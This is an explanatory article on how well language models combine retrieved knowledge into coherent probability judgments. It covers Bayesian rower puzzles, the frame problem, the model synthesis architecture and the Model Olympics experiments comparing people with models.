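# Can language models combine what they know into a consistent picture of a new situation, as people do?

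## Retrieving knowledge, combining it and staying consistent

Judging an unfamiliar situation takes two abilities, retrieval and integration. *Retrieval* is bringing relevant facts, variables and causal links to mind. Someone judging a canoe race between strangers, for example, has to recall that a rower's strength lasts from race to race, that effort varies, and that a strong rower who takes it easy can lose to a weaker one. *Integration* is combining that knowledge with the results so far to reach judgments that fit together. Language models have absorbed an enormous amount of knowledge, but it is less clear how well they integrate it. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggested that the models are relatively good at retrieval and relatively poor at integration, at least compared with people.

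### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections developers adjust through training. In pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers reward the kinds of answer they want and penalise others. What the model learns about any subject, such as rowing, is spread across the strengths of the connections. Nothing in this process forces the model's answer about one rower to agree with its answer about another.

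Many models now write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to produce a long one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and forced each clue to fit, arguing for instance that the cube is white but looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Both responses mentioned coffee, but the better answer came from checking the candidates against all the clues. A chain of thought might therefore help with integration in particular, though one riddle is weak evidence.

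*Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that a model has no single probability for an answer, because the probability the network assigns to the first word of a reply may not match the reply it would go on to write. Experimenters often ask the model to state a probability, as they would ask a person, and treat that number as its judgment.

### Two rowers, four races

Suppose two rowers, A and C, race each other in canoes. One is faster, and before any race each is equally likely to be the faster one. The faster rower wins unless they slack, which happens one time in five, independently in each race. The slower rower never slacks. A wins three races and C wins one. Is A faster? Did A slack in the race that A lost? Will A win the next race?

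The puzzle is a simplified version of the canoe stories that Wong and colleagues used, in which each athlete has a constant strength and an effort that varies from race to race. Nobody observes who is faster or who slacked, so a reasoner has to infer these *latent variables*. A *causal graph*, a diagram of which variables directly influence which, would have one point for "who is faster" with arrows to all four results. Each result would also have its own "did the faster rower slack?" point with an arrow to it. The textbook chapter *Patterns of inference* explains that influence in such graphs runs only in the direction of the arrows, but information runs both ways. Slacking changes the result, so the result is evidence about slacking. The graph and its probabilities form a *local world model*, a small representation of the variables that matter in one situation and how they depend on each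 other.

The rules of the puzzle give *conditional probabilities*, the probability of one thing given another, written with a vertical bar:

P(A wins a race | A is faster) = 4/5

P(A wins a race | C is faster) = 1/5

These run from cause to result, and the question runs the other way. Bayes' rule turns them round. Take each possibility, multiply its starting probability by the probability it gives to what happened, and divide by the total. The two starting probabilities are equal here, so they cancel, and only the results matter:

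If A is faster: 4/5 × 4/5 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 64/625

If C is faster: 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 4/625

P(A is faster | results) = 64 / (64 + 4) = 16/17, or about 0.94

Each win for A multiplies the odds that A is faster by four, and each loss divides them by four. Three wins bring the odds to 64 to 1 and a loss brings them back to 16 to 1, so the probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.94. The order of the wins and the loss doesn't affect the final probability.

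In the lost race, either C is the faster rower and won in the ordinary way, or A is faster and slacked. So A slacked in that race if and only if A is the faster rower, which again has probability 16/17, even though slacking is uncommon in general.

The next race needs both possibilities, each weighted by its probability:

P(A wins next) = 16/17 × 4/5 + 1/17 × 1/5 = 13/17, or about 0.76

This weighted sum is the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests language models on it using problems with the same structure. In one problem, the model has to judge whether a textile plant will close, using reports from newspapers whose reliability it must infer from their track records. In the correct solution, one newspaper has a 0.258 probability of being careful. The chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114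 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The two explanations of A's loss compete. If a reasoner learns that C is faster, that fully explains the loss, and the probability that A slacked drops from 16/17 to zero. This is *explaining away*: lowering belief in one cause of an observed effect on learning that another cause was present. *Patterns of inference* gives a medical example in which the probability falls but not to zero. The example is a *probabilistic program*, code that describes how uncertain quantities arise and lets a computer calculate probabilities given evidence. In the program, colds and lung disease are unrelated and both cause coughing. About 2 per cent of people have lung disease (the chapter's prose gives 1 in 1,000, which does not match its code). Given a cough, the probability rises to about 50 per cent. If the patient also has a cold, it falls to about 3 per cent, and if not, it rises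 to about 91 per cent. Without the evidence of the cough, learning about the cold would not change the probability of lung disease.

### What retrieval supplies and what integration does

The puzzle above states its assumptions. An ordinary story about a race leaves them out, so the reasoner has to retrieve them: that good rowers sometimes slack, roughly how often they do, and that speed carries over from one race to the next while slacking does not. A reasoner who never thought of slacking could not explain a record of three to one, which is impossible if the faster rower always wins. Integration is everything after retrieval, from multiplying the four results together to carrying the 16/17 forward into the next race.

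A reasoner can retrieve all the right facts and still fail to combine them consistently. Suppose a reasoner answers each question about rowers A and C from whichever fact seems most relevant. A has won three of their four races, so A is probably faster (0.9). Slacking happens one time in five, so A probably did not slack in the lost race (0.2 that A slacked). C won the latest race, so the next is a toss-up (0.5). Each answer is sensible alone, but no two are consistent, because each implies a different probability that A is faster. A slacked in the lost race only if A is the faster rower, and vice versa, so the second answer implies a probability of 0.2, while the third implies 0.5. Wong and colleagues noticed something like the third answer in the language models they tested, where a single loss often cancelled or reversed the favourite's lead, although they describe that analysis as tentative.

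*Beyond Calibration* cites the classical objection to such a set of answers, which is that anyone who holds them can be made to take a sure loss. If the reasoner will trade at the stated prices, a bookmaker can sell them a ticket for 90 pence that pays £1 if A is faster, and buy from them for 20 pence a ticket that pays £1 if A slacked in the lost race. The two tickets pay out in exactly the same circumstances, so the payouts cancel and the reasoner loses 70 pence whatever happened.

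### Coherent, accurate, human-like

*Local coherence* means that all of a reasoner's judgments about one situation agree with each other under the rules of probability. *Accuracy* is closeness to the correct probability where someone can calculate it, and otherwise to what actually happened. *Human-likeness* is closeness to the judgments that people give. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished the first two, calling them "coherence" and "correspondence". Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, complains that later writers used both words so broadly that it was hard to tell what they meant, so the narrow senses are worth keeping.

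Coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose the story leaves out how often the faster rower slacks, the true rate is one in five, and a reasoner takes it to be two in five. The same calculation then gives different answers, which agree with each other perfectly well:

| Reasoner | A is faster | A slacked in the lost race | A wins next | Coherent? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rate, correct calculation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 | yes | yes |
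| Wrong rate, correct calculation | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 | yes | no |
| Correct rate, three separate guesses | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | no | first answer only |

The reasoner with the wrong rate has a retrieval problem and the guesser has an integration problem. Both would lose marks on a test of accuracy alone, but their scores wouldn't show which problem each one had.

Current models show the same gap. Potash compared each model's direct answers with the answers implied by its own component judgments, and with the correct answers. When the direct and implied answers agreed closely for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, they were still off by an average of 0.25 on the log-odds scale, or about six percentage points for a probability near one half. Across the seven models, errors were small when an item stated every number and far larger when it used words such as "usually" and left the model to choose a number.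 Some of the extra error arises because the correct answer assumes one particular meaning of "usually", which a model may not share.

The link from accuracy to coherence is stronger. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, note that perfectly accurate probabilities must also be coherent, and that for any incoherent set there is a coherent one that is closer to the truth whatever the outcome. Suppose the guesser's first two answers, 0.9 and 0.2, are each penalized by their squared distance from 1 if the statement is true and from 0 if it is false. Their total penalty is 0.65 if A is faster and 0.85 if not. Replacing both answers with 0.55 cuts these totals to about 0.41 and 0.61, with no new information about rowing.

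Earlier studies of doctors and economists had not found this link between coherence and accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested it by asking 268 people, from poker novices to experts, to estimate how often three-card combinations turn up in 1,000 deals. Estimates for a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes should add up to 1,000. The researchers measured coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another, so that noise in the same answers could not create a false link. In every group, more coherent people tended to be more accurate. Incoherence is therefore a reasonable but imperfect warning sign of error.

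Human-likeness can come apart from both. People who commit the *conjunction fallacy* rank "A and B" as more probable than A alone, for instance by finding "A slacked after a late night" likelier than "A slacked". A model that gave the same ranking would be human-like and incoherent. The reverse also happens. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models problems in which two independent causes can produce one effect, compared their answers with those that 48 students had given in a 2017 study by Rehder and Waldmann, and measured explaining away as

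P(cause 1 | effect, no cause 2) − P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2)

The medical program above would score about 0.88. The students scored about 0.1, and most models scored well above that. The experimenters supplied no rates, so no single figure is correct. Most models followed the stated causal rule more strictly than people did, which made them less human-like but not less coherent.

A model's answers can also be neither rational nor human-like. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into rational, human-like but irrational, and neither, and some answers do fall into the last category. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) found that the seven older models it tested often went wrong in ways that people do not.

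This matters for the claim about integration because Wong and colleagues scored their models by how closely they matched people. A model can differ from people without contradicting itself, so concluding from that difference that it is inconsistent also requires knowing that people's own judgments in these situations are coherent.

### Why the standard is local

Nobody keeps all their beliefs consistent. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He held each belief but never all three together, which he explained by saying that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. The inconsistency did no harm until he considered the three beliefs together, and then he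 changed his mind about both directions. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, defends the same general picture, in which a person can have information available for some purposes and not for others.

Consistency across all beliefs is also hard to achieve in practice. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and a fully general set of beliefs would have to assign a probability to each combination. Every added fact doubles the number. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe exact coherence over complex real-world events as often computationally intractable. No person comes close to it, so it would be unreasonable to expect it of a language model.

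Staying consistent within one situation is much less demanding. The two rowers involve five yes-or-no unknowns, one for who is faster and four for slacking, which makes 32 combinations. Only two of these fit the race results, one with A as the faster rower and one with C. The questions also arrive together and concern the same people and races, so a reasoner can't excuse an inconsistency, as Lewis could, by saying that the conflicting beliefs were never considered together.

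## The theory that people build a small model for each situation

Wong and colleagues tested the theory that people handle a new situation by picking out the few things that matter, building a small model of them on the spot, and reasoning only inside that model. The result of a tug-of-war match, for example, seems to depend on things such as who is strong, who is trying and who won last time, but a wet field, a stomach bug or a quarrel between teammates could also change it. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, and someone who tried to miss nothing would have to consult everything they know, which is far too much to reason over consistently.

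### The frame problem

The difficulty is known as the *frame problem*, and it began as a narrow puzzle in artificial intelligence that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then carries it into the garden. People would use common sense to conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. The two rules establish only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour again. A programmer can add a rule for each property that an action doesn't change, but M kinds of action and N properties would need almost M × N such rules. Researchers have largely solved this version by finding ways to state that things stay as they are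 unless there is evidence otherwise.

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor used the name for the wider question of how a mind with an enormous number of beliefs knows which ones to reconsider when something happens. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. It has to update its belief about where the cup is, and can ignore the room temperature. But if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Checking every belief would take too long, and checking only beliefs about the cup would miss the spoon.

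Telling the robot to check only what is relevant doesn't help, because relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf that the cup was covering matters instead. A rule for recognising the task would need a further rule about which features of the situation to look at, and so on without end. Faster searching alone wouldn't solve the problem. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to think of combining those two words. Fodor compared the problem to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking, and considered it a fundamental barrier to explaining this kind of thought as computation.

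### From one large model to many small ones

In 1943, before the frame problem was described, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people think with internal models. Philip Johnson-Laird brought the idea into cognitive science in 1980. A *mental model* in this sense is a structured representation of some part of the world that a person can use to keep track of what is happening and try out possibilities. More recently, researchers have written such models as probabilistic programs and matched people's judgments about many things, including falling blocks and other people's goals. But each program covers only the situation it was written for, so a tug-of-war program with variables for strength and effort has no variable for a pulled muscle.

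Which small model should a reasoner use, then? Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, treat this as a trade-off. They suppose that everything a person knows about causes forms one huge causal graph, and that a smaller model leaves out some of its variables. If P stands for the probabilities in the full model and P* for those in a smaller one, the best small model is the one with the lowest value of

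KL(P ‖ P*) + cost(P*)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures, in bits, how far the small model's answer to the question is from the full model's. Leaving out a variable is worthwhile when the effort saved in calculating with the small model outweighs the accuracy lost.

Their main example is Mary, who is wearing cycling gloves. Does she have her bicycle with her? Probably, unless she has lost her usual gloves and is wearing these instead. In one version, cycling and losing the gloves each have a probability of one half, and either one makes her wear the cycling gloves for certain. If she is cycling, she certainly has the bicycle. The gloves and the bicycle also each turn up 5 per cent of the time for no particular reason. The full model then gives

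P(wearing cycling gloves) = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.7625

P(cycling | gloves) = 0.5 / 0.7625 = 0.656

P(bicycle | gloves) = 0.656 + 0.344 × 0.05 = 0.673

A reasoner who never thinks of the lost gloves gets 0.955 from the same calculation. That reasoner's answers are consistent with each other but overconfident.

The overconfidence can even help. Suppose the reasoner guesses "bicycle" or "no bicycle" by imagining one case at random from their model. The guess is right 56 per cent of the time with the full model and 66 per cent with the small one, because the bicycle is the more likely answer and the small model produces it more often. This version of the story is also extreme. Across more than seven million settings of the probabilities, leaving out the lost gloves made the model worse by only 0.06 bits on average.

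Earlier experiments had found that people often ignore alternative causes when they predict an effect, but consider them when they reason from an effect back to its cause. Icard and Goodman calculated that ignoring them introduces an error of about 0.36 bits on average in prediction and at least 0.9 in diagnosis, so people simplify where it does less harm. This pattern holds only loosely, because people also ignore alternatives in particular cases where the resulting mistake is serious. A bigger problem is that working out which small model is best requires knowing the full model. Icard and Goodman acknowledge that they take a "god's eye" view and leave open how a mind finds the right small model while it is thinking.

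### Writing the model from scratch

Brooke-Wilson, a cognitive scientist and philosopher now at Yale, proposed an answer in a 2023 MIT dissertation, *Bounded Rationality as a Strategy for Cognitive Science*. On this account, the mind builds a small model for each task, using whatever it can recall that seems relevant, rather than trimming down one giant model. A system that works this way is called a *model synthesis architecture* (MSA). The term covers both the theory of the mind and computer programs built on the same plan.

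Wong and colleagues put the theory in symbols. Ideally, a reasoner would work out

P(A | task, K)

Here A stands for the answers (not for the rower of the earlier puzzle) and K for everything the reasoner knows. The task has three parts: a description of the background, some observations and the questions. Since nobody can calculate this in general, the theory replaces it in two steps:

P(A | task, K) ≈ P(A | task, K′)

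P(A | task, K′) ≈ P(A | M)

K′ is the small part of K that the reasoner brings to mind for this task, and M is the ad hoc model that the reasoner builds from it, with the observations included. There may be several candidate models, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which case the reasoner chooses the one with the highest Φ(Mᵢ, task), where Φ (phi) is a score for how useful the model is likely to be. The score might weigh expected accuracy against the effort of calculation, as Icard and Goodman do, but the reasoner has to estimate it without a full model to compare against.

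Either approximation can be poor. K′ may leave out something important, or M may misrepresent what K′ contains. The theory implies only that answers calculated within M will agree with one another.

### One injured shoulder, from sentence to answer

The first working version, from 2025, builds on a system that Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) described in *From Word Models to World Models*. They used a language model to translate English sentences into a probabilistic program, then used Bayesian inference in that program to do the reasoning. They called this *rational meaning construction* and demonstrated it on tug-of-war matches, family trees, objects on a kitchen table and people's plans. Their English sentences spelled out the structure the program needed, whereas the 2025 system also has to supply whatever the story leaves unsaid.

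It uses Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, and writes its programs in the language WebPPL. At each stage, the prompt includes worked examples from other sports and situations, but none from the sport in question. In one story, Kay beats Avery in the first tug-of-war match but strains a shoulder muscle, which limits Kay's pulling from then on.

The language model begins by *parsing*, which means turning each sentence into code. Slightly simplified, the sentence about Kay becomes

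    observe: pulled_muscle_in_shoulder(Kay, match 1) and beat(Kay, Avery, match 1)

At this point the two functions are only names, which a later stage has to define. The questions go through the same process, so a question about Kay's effort in the second match becomes a request for effort(Kay, match 2). The line of code records the injury and the win but not the lasting effect on Kay's pulling, which the next stage has to add back.

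In that stage, called *retrieval*, the language model writes a description in ordinary English of everything it treats as relevant and how each thing matters. In Kay's case, it wrote that pulled muscles are rare and affect the matches that come after the injury. It also wrote that an athlete's pull starts from their strength, falls if they were injured in an earlier match, and rises or falls with effort. It added that stronger athletes probably try harder, which was not in the information it was given. In its description, a team's pull is the average of its members' pulls, and the team that pulls harder wins.

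Along with the description, the language model lists which quantities depend on which, forming a *dependency graph*:

- effort depends on strength
- injury in any earlier match depends on injury in each match
- an athlete's pull depends on strength, earlier injury and effort
- a team's pull depends on its athletes' pulls
- the winner depends on the teams' pulls

Wong and colleagues included the graph because they found that the finished programs followed the descriptions more closely with it. The language model writes eight versions of the description and graph, scores them, and keeps the best.

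Now it writes the *probabilistic program*, which needs numbers. "Rare" becomes a 5 per cent chance of injury per match, and pulling less hard becomes a multiplication by 0.7:

    injured(athlete, match) = true with probability 0.05
    pull(athlete, match) = strength × (0.7 if injured earlier, otherwise 1) × effort / 100

In this program, an injured Kay at 80 per cent effort pulls as hard as an equally strong, healthy athlete at 56 per cent effort.

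The injury also changes what we can infer about Kay from a later result. Suppose Kay and the next opponent have different strengths, drawn at random from 60, 80 and 100, and both pull with full effort. If Kay were healthy, a loss would prove that Kay was the weaker of the two. But an injured Kay loses in five of the six possible pairings, and has the lower strength in only three of those five. A loss therefore raises the probability that Kay has the lower strength only from 0.5 to 0.6, because the injury may have caused the loss.

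The program may contain an error. Its comments refer to injuries in previous matches, but the helper function that looks for them has "inclusive" in its name, which suggests that it also counts the current match. If so, the program assumes that Kay beat Avery at only 70 per cent of normal strength, and it will overestimate how strong Kay is. The system often made mistakes about timing. It failed to recognise that an injury limits an athlete only after it happens, until the researchers gave it ready-made functions for before and after.

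The last stage is *inference*, by a method called rejection sampling. The computer runs the program many times, each time inventing a complete tournament with its own strengths, efforts, injuries and results. It discards every run that contradicts the story, then estimates the probability that Kay wins the next match as the fraction of the remaining tournaments in which Kay wins it. The method is simple, but it discards most runs. Kay is injured in the first match in only one run in 20, and if Kay beats Avery in half of those, only one run in 40 is kept. Keeping 500 runs, the number used for stories like this one, would take about 20,000 attempts, and more once the story includes other matches.

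The answers are coherent because they all come from the same set of imaginary tournaments, not from a separate guess for each question. Kay has one strength in each tournament, and it affects every match there.

In principle Φ selects the most useful model, but in practice the system takes the first program that runs and returns answers. It doesn't check whether 5 per cent and 0.7 are realistic. The language model does more than retrieve facts, since it has to combine strength, effort and injury in one program, but it leaves the calculation to that program. If the system's answers are better than the language model's own, that suggests the language model struggles to weigh evidence and keep its answers consistent, rather than to understand how the parts of a situation are connected.

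This is a practical response to the frame problem. The language model has learned from a vast amount of text what tends to go with what, so a mention of a shoulder brings up the right associations without a rule that defines relevance. That is some evidence against Fodor's pessimism, but the system cannot detect when it has missed something relevant, such as the spoon in the cup.

### Tenenbaum's case for a rational core

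*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) makes the broader argument for this design. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT and a senior author on the 2025 paper, argues that intelligence starts from a rational core, which is the ability to model the world, judge what is likely, and choose actions that serve one's goals. Language then greatly extends that core by letting people learn from each other and recall distant memories. Tenenbaum thinks AI companies have this backwards, because they train systems on language and hope that reasoning will emerge.

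Some of the evidence comes from creatures without language. Infants understand a good deal about the world before they can speak, and mice handle new physical situations well with brains about a thousand times smaller than a human's. Other evidence is that language and reasoning rely on different systems in the brain. GPT-2, a small, early language model, can predict activity in the brain's language areas and how long people take to read a surprising sentence, but it is far worse at causal and social reasoning.

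Tenenbaum also points to the uneven abilities of language models. OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1 per cent of American high school students on a difficult mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest but less than 75 per cent on one for third and fourth graders. Newer models have since replaced both.

The most direct evidence comes from studies of toy blocks. In January 2025, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues published a study which found that image-processing language models struggled to match people's judgments of whether a stack of blocks would fall, although they could name the blocks' colours. Years earlier, a Bayesian model that simulates the falling blocks had matched people's judgments closely. Cedegao Zhang, Tenenbaum and others later had a language model turn verbal descriptions of red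 and yellow blocks on a table into code for such simulations. The simulations predicted people's judgments about which colour of block would mostly fall off the table if it were bumped, almost as well as simulations had in the original study, which used pictures.

The block studies support having language models handle words and simulations handle physics. But people had written part of the simulation code, and Tenenbaum calls this a major challenge for the whole approach, since nobody writes the code in people's heads. The mice show that a brain can model the world without language, but they don't show that it uses anything like a program, and a mouse's brain is itself a network of neurons. The failures of particular language models show only what one kind of training produced, so they don't establish the limits of training in general.

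Tenenbaum expects scaling, meaning training ever larger models on ever more data, to keep bringing economic gains, and calls it a bet worth pursuing for anyone with a trillion dollars. But Tenenbaum finds it less promising as a route to human-like thought. According to the essay, whether the mind really works like an MSA is still an open question.

### How a network could integrate without a program

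A neural network can combine evidence correctly without writing a program. In the puzzle about two rowers, the answers to all three questions depend only on one rower's wins minus losses. A network that learned to keep this tally and base every answer on it would be perfectly coherent. Training could encourage this, because a shared tally predicts results better than separate guesses.

Some advocates of scaling argue that language expresses so much of human thought that a good enough predictor of language would in effect have to build an internal model of all of cognition. Wong and colleagues described this in 2023 as the most extreme version of the case for scaling.

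In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) offer a more modest reason to take networks seriously. They argue that systems trained on rich, realistic data generalise in qualitatively different ways from systems trained on simplified tasks, so a network that fails after narrow training might succeed after broader training.

The other is that simple experiments often cannot distinguish between mechanisms. Someone who regularly walks north across a campus to the music school may discover a café just off the route. Later, they can head for the café both quickly, as if recalling a stored answer, and flexibly, as if planning afresh. Carvalho and other colleagues proposed that people rehearse possible detours in advance and store the results. Testing this idea required a large virtual environment, because planning in a small one is so quick that it looks the same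 as recalling a stored plan.

The same problem affects the MSA. If people's answers about a short sports story match a Bayesian program's, the match alone doesn't show whether the people built a model on the spot or reused ways of combining evidence that they learned long ago.

Carvalho and Lampinen, however, describe their approach as compatible with symbolic models, such as Bayesian models and program synthesis, provided that the models learn. They object to theories that have only been tested in narrow conditions.

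Marcel Binz and colleagues took a more direct approach with Centaur (2024), a language model that they trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Wong and colleagues call language models a compelling account of the mind's architecture in their own right, and leave a comparison with models like Centaur to future work. Carvalho and Lampinen, by contrast, want models that express a theory, and they regard black-box networks trained to reproduce experimental data as, at best, a tool for designing experiments. A network that reproduced people's answers well would show that no explicit program is needed to predict those answers, but it would not show how people arrive at them, since a network could learn to imitate people equally well whether or not they use small mental models.

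### Predictions for unfamiliar situations

The two views differ most when something new enters the story, such as Kay's shoulder injury. The injury should affect several judgments at once. Kay is less likely to win the next match, a loss is weaker evidence about Kay's strength, and a win suggests more strength or effort than the same win by a healthy athlete.

If people build a small model for each situation, their judgments should change together like this however odd the new detail is, because the judgments all come from one model. Their mistakes should be linked too. Someone who overestimates the injury should underestimate Kay's chance of winning and also make too many excuses for a loss. The theory does not predict that people will be right, since they may build the wrong model.

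If integration instead depends on combinations learned from experience, some of these judgments should be easier than others. Stories of injured athletes losing are common, so a network could easily learn that Kay's chances fall. It might miss the subtler point that the injury also changes what can be inferred from a loss. Its answers should then become less consistent with each other as situations differ more from its training data. Supporters of broad training would expect this weakness to shrink as the data cover more of the world.

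If a language model stayed consistent in truly unfamiliar situations without an outside program, that would be evidence that such a program isn't needed. Inconsistent answers from the model would support the MSA as a theory of how people think only if people answered the same questions consistently.

Reasoning models make the contrast less sharp. In a chain of thought, a model can list the variables, give them numbers and work through the calculation, which amounts to building a small model in words. Wong and colleagues did not test leading reasoning models, but expected them to do better on these tasks unaided and to write better programs inside an MSA. If reasoning models became coherent by building such models themselves, that would support the idea that small models help with integration, but it would also make the separate program unnecessary.

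## The Model Olympics experiments on unfamiliar sports stories

To test these predictions, Wong and colleagues wrote the *Model Olympics*, a set of short stories about invented sports tournaments. They asked people, a language model and probabilistic programs the same questions about each story, and measured how closely each model's answers matched people's. Over three experiments, the stories left more and more for the reader to work out.

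*Structured, flexible, and robust* (Collins, Wong and colleagues, 2022) had already compared people with earlier language models on unfamiliar planning and explanation problems. People did far better than the models. A hybrid called Parse-and-Solve, which adds a symbolic reasoning program to a language model, adapted better to new planning problems. Wong and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, say the earlier models departed further from people as the scenarios became stranger. The Model Olympics tests whether the same is true of judgments under uncertainty.

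### The stories and their questions

The stories cover three sports. Tug-of-war results depend on strength, which is constant, and effort, which varies, as in the story about Kay's shoulder. Psychologists have published studies with similar tug-of-war stories, so these may have been in a language model's training data. Canoe racing has the same causal structure, but the researchers invented the setting, so a model could not have learned the answers from an earlier publication. The biathlon combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting. Strength is constant here too, but shooting accuracy replaces effort, and the researchers expected this sport to be the least familiar to participants.

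Each story follows one of 16 patterns of results. Twelve come from the earlier tug-of-war research, and the other four add an upset to an otherwise steady record. The researchers drew six patterns at random for each sport, which made 18 stories. They gave the athletes gender-neutral names so that nobody would guess strength from a name.

One tug-of-war story reports three matches:

| Match | Winners | Losers |
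|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blake and Casey | Peyton and Avery |
| 2 | Avery and Casey | Peyton and Blake |
| 3 | Avery and Blake | Peyton and Casey |

It comes with eight questions, here slightly shortened:

- Out of 100 random athletes, where does Peyton rank in strength? Where does Avery? Where does Blake?
- From 0 to 100 per cent, how much effort did Peyton put into the second match? How much did Avery? How much did Blake?
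- In a new match, Peyton and Avery face Blake and Gale. Who would win, and by how much?
- In another new match, Peyton and Blake face Avery and Gale. Who would win, and by how much?

Every story has three questions about something constant, three about something that varies, and two predictions. The researchers chose questions whose answers should depend on each other.

To see how they depend on each other here, suppose for a moment that everyone always pulls with the same effort, and write P, A, B and C for the strengths of Peyton, Avery, Blake and Casey. The first two results mean that

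P + A < B + C

P + B < A + C

Adding these and cancelling A and B leaves 2P < 2C, so Peyton is weaker than Casey. By the same reasoning, the other pairs of results show that Peyton is weaker than Avery and Blake. If athletes' strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average estimate is 20 for Peyton and about 67 each for Avery, Blake and Casey. Gale's strength is unknown, so the best guess is 50. In the first new match, Peyton and Avery have a combined strength of about 87 against 117 for Blake and Gale, so they should expect to lose.

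But Peyton might be an average athlete who slacked three times, so the estimates should move back towards the middle. Someone who thinks Peyton was trying hard should also think Peyton is weaker.

Avery and Blake each won two matches and lost the one they played alongside Peyton, so a reasoner should give them identical strength ratings and make the same prediction for both new matches. It should rate their efforts in the second match slightly differently, because Avery won it and Blake lost it.

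### Three experiments with progressively less help

| Experiment | What participants read about the sport | Stories | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How strength and effort (or accuracy) vary, and how they decide a result | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | Only that strength and effort (or accuracy) matter | The same 18, with new names | 80 |
| 3 | As in Experiment 2, plus a new fact from another participant | 9 | 20 writers and 20 judges |

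In Experiment 1, the tug-of-war background explains that most athletes usually pull with moderately high effort but sometimes use only a fraction of their strength, and that a team's pull is the total of its members' pulls. In Experiment 2, participants had to supply such details themselves.

Each person in these two experiments judged two stories from each sport, so about 26 people judged each story. (The paper lists 78 people for Experiment 1 in the main text but 76 in the supplement.) Most participants in Experiment 1 also read stories about synchronised diving, which the researchers dropped because people seemed confused by the sport and disagreed widely.

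Participants had to study a story for 15 seconds before they could answer. They clicked five times on a slider for each question. Five clicks in one place meant certainty, two clusters meant two possibilities, and widely spread clicks meant general uncertainty. In Experiment 1, the median participant took 2.24 minutes to make all 40 clicks for a story, or about three seconds a click, which leaves little time for deliberate calculation.

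For Experiment 3, the researchers first asked 20 people to act as sports commentators. Each writer answered the questions about a story, then added a detail that would make a particular result in one of the new matches more or less likely. One wrote that Ness had just felt an energy drink kick in. Others wrote that an athlete was new to canoe racing, or was so tired from lack of sleep that they could barely stay awake. The example of Kay's shoulder injury in the previous section also came from one of these writers.

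The writers produced 81 comments, and the researchers kept nine. They excluded writers who had not changed their own prediction in the requested direction, who seemed to have used a language model, or who wrote obvious spam. They also dropped comments longer than one sentence, then chose comments about a single athlete and a single new event or trait. Twenty new participants then judged all nine stories, five about tug-of-war and four about canoe racing.

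This selection makes the experiment less open-ended than it sounds. An energy drink that affects one athlete is easy to add to a program as one new variable. The researchers left out comments about things like rain, which affects every athlete, perhaps some more than others.

### The models and the two measures

The MSA, described in the previous section, generated ten programs for each story, each standing in for one participant. The researchers also wrote a program by hand for each sport. They used these hand-written models only in Experiments 1 and 2, because the models had no variables for energy drinks or injuries.

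The main baseline was the MSA's own language model, Llama-3.1-70B, without a program. One version answered directly, and the other wrote out a chain of thought first. The model received the participants' instructions, with a description of the slider in place of the tutorial videos, and produced five numbers for each question. Its context included all its earlier answers about the story, so it could have used its estimate of Peyton's strength when predicting Peyton's next match. Any inconsistency between the two therefore wouldn't be due to separate questioning.

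Wong and colleagues compared the models with people in two ways. One was R², the square of the correlation between the average human answer and the average model answer to each question. R² is 1 if plotting one set of averages against the other gives a straight line, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Suppose people rate three athletes at 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates them at 40, 50 and 60. R² is 1, even though the model's ratings are much closer together than people's.

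The *Wasserstein distance* compares whole distributions, and a lower distance means a closer match. If each set of clicks were a pile of earth spread over the slider, the distance would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. The researchers sorted clicks into ten equal buckets before calculating it. Suppose half of people's clicks about a person's effort fall between 30 and 40 (the person slacked) and half between 70 and 80 (the person tried), while all of a model's clicks fall between 50 and 60. The averages are the same, but every click has to move two buckets, so the distance is 20 points.

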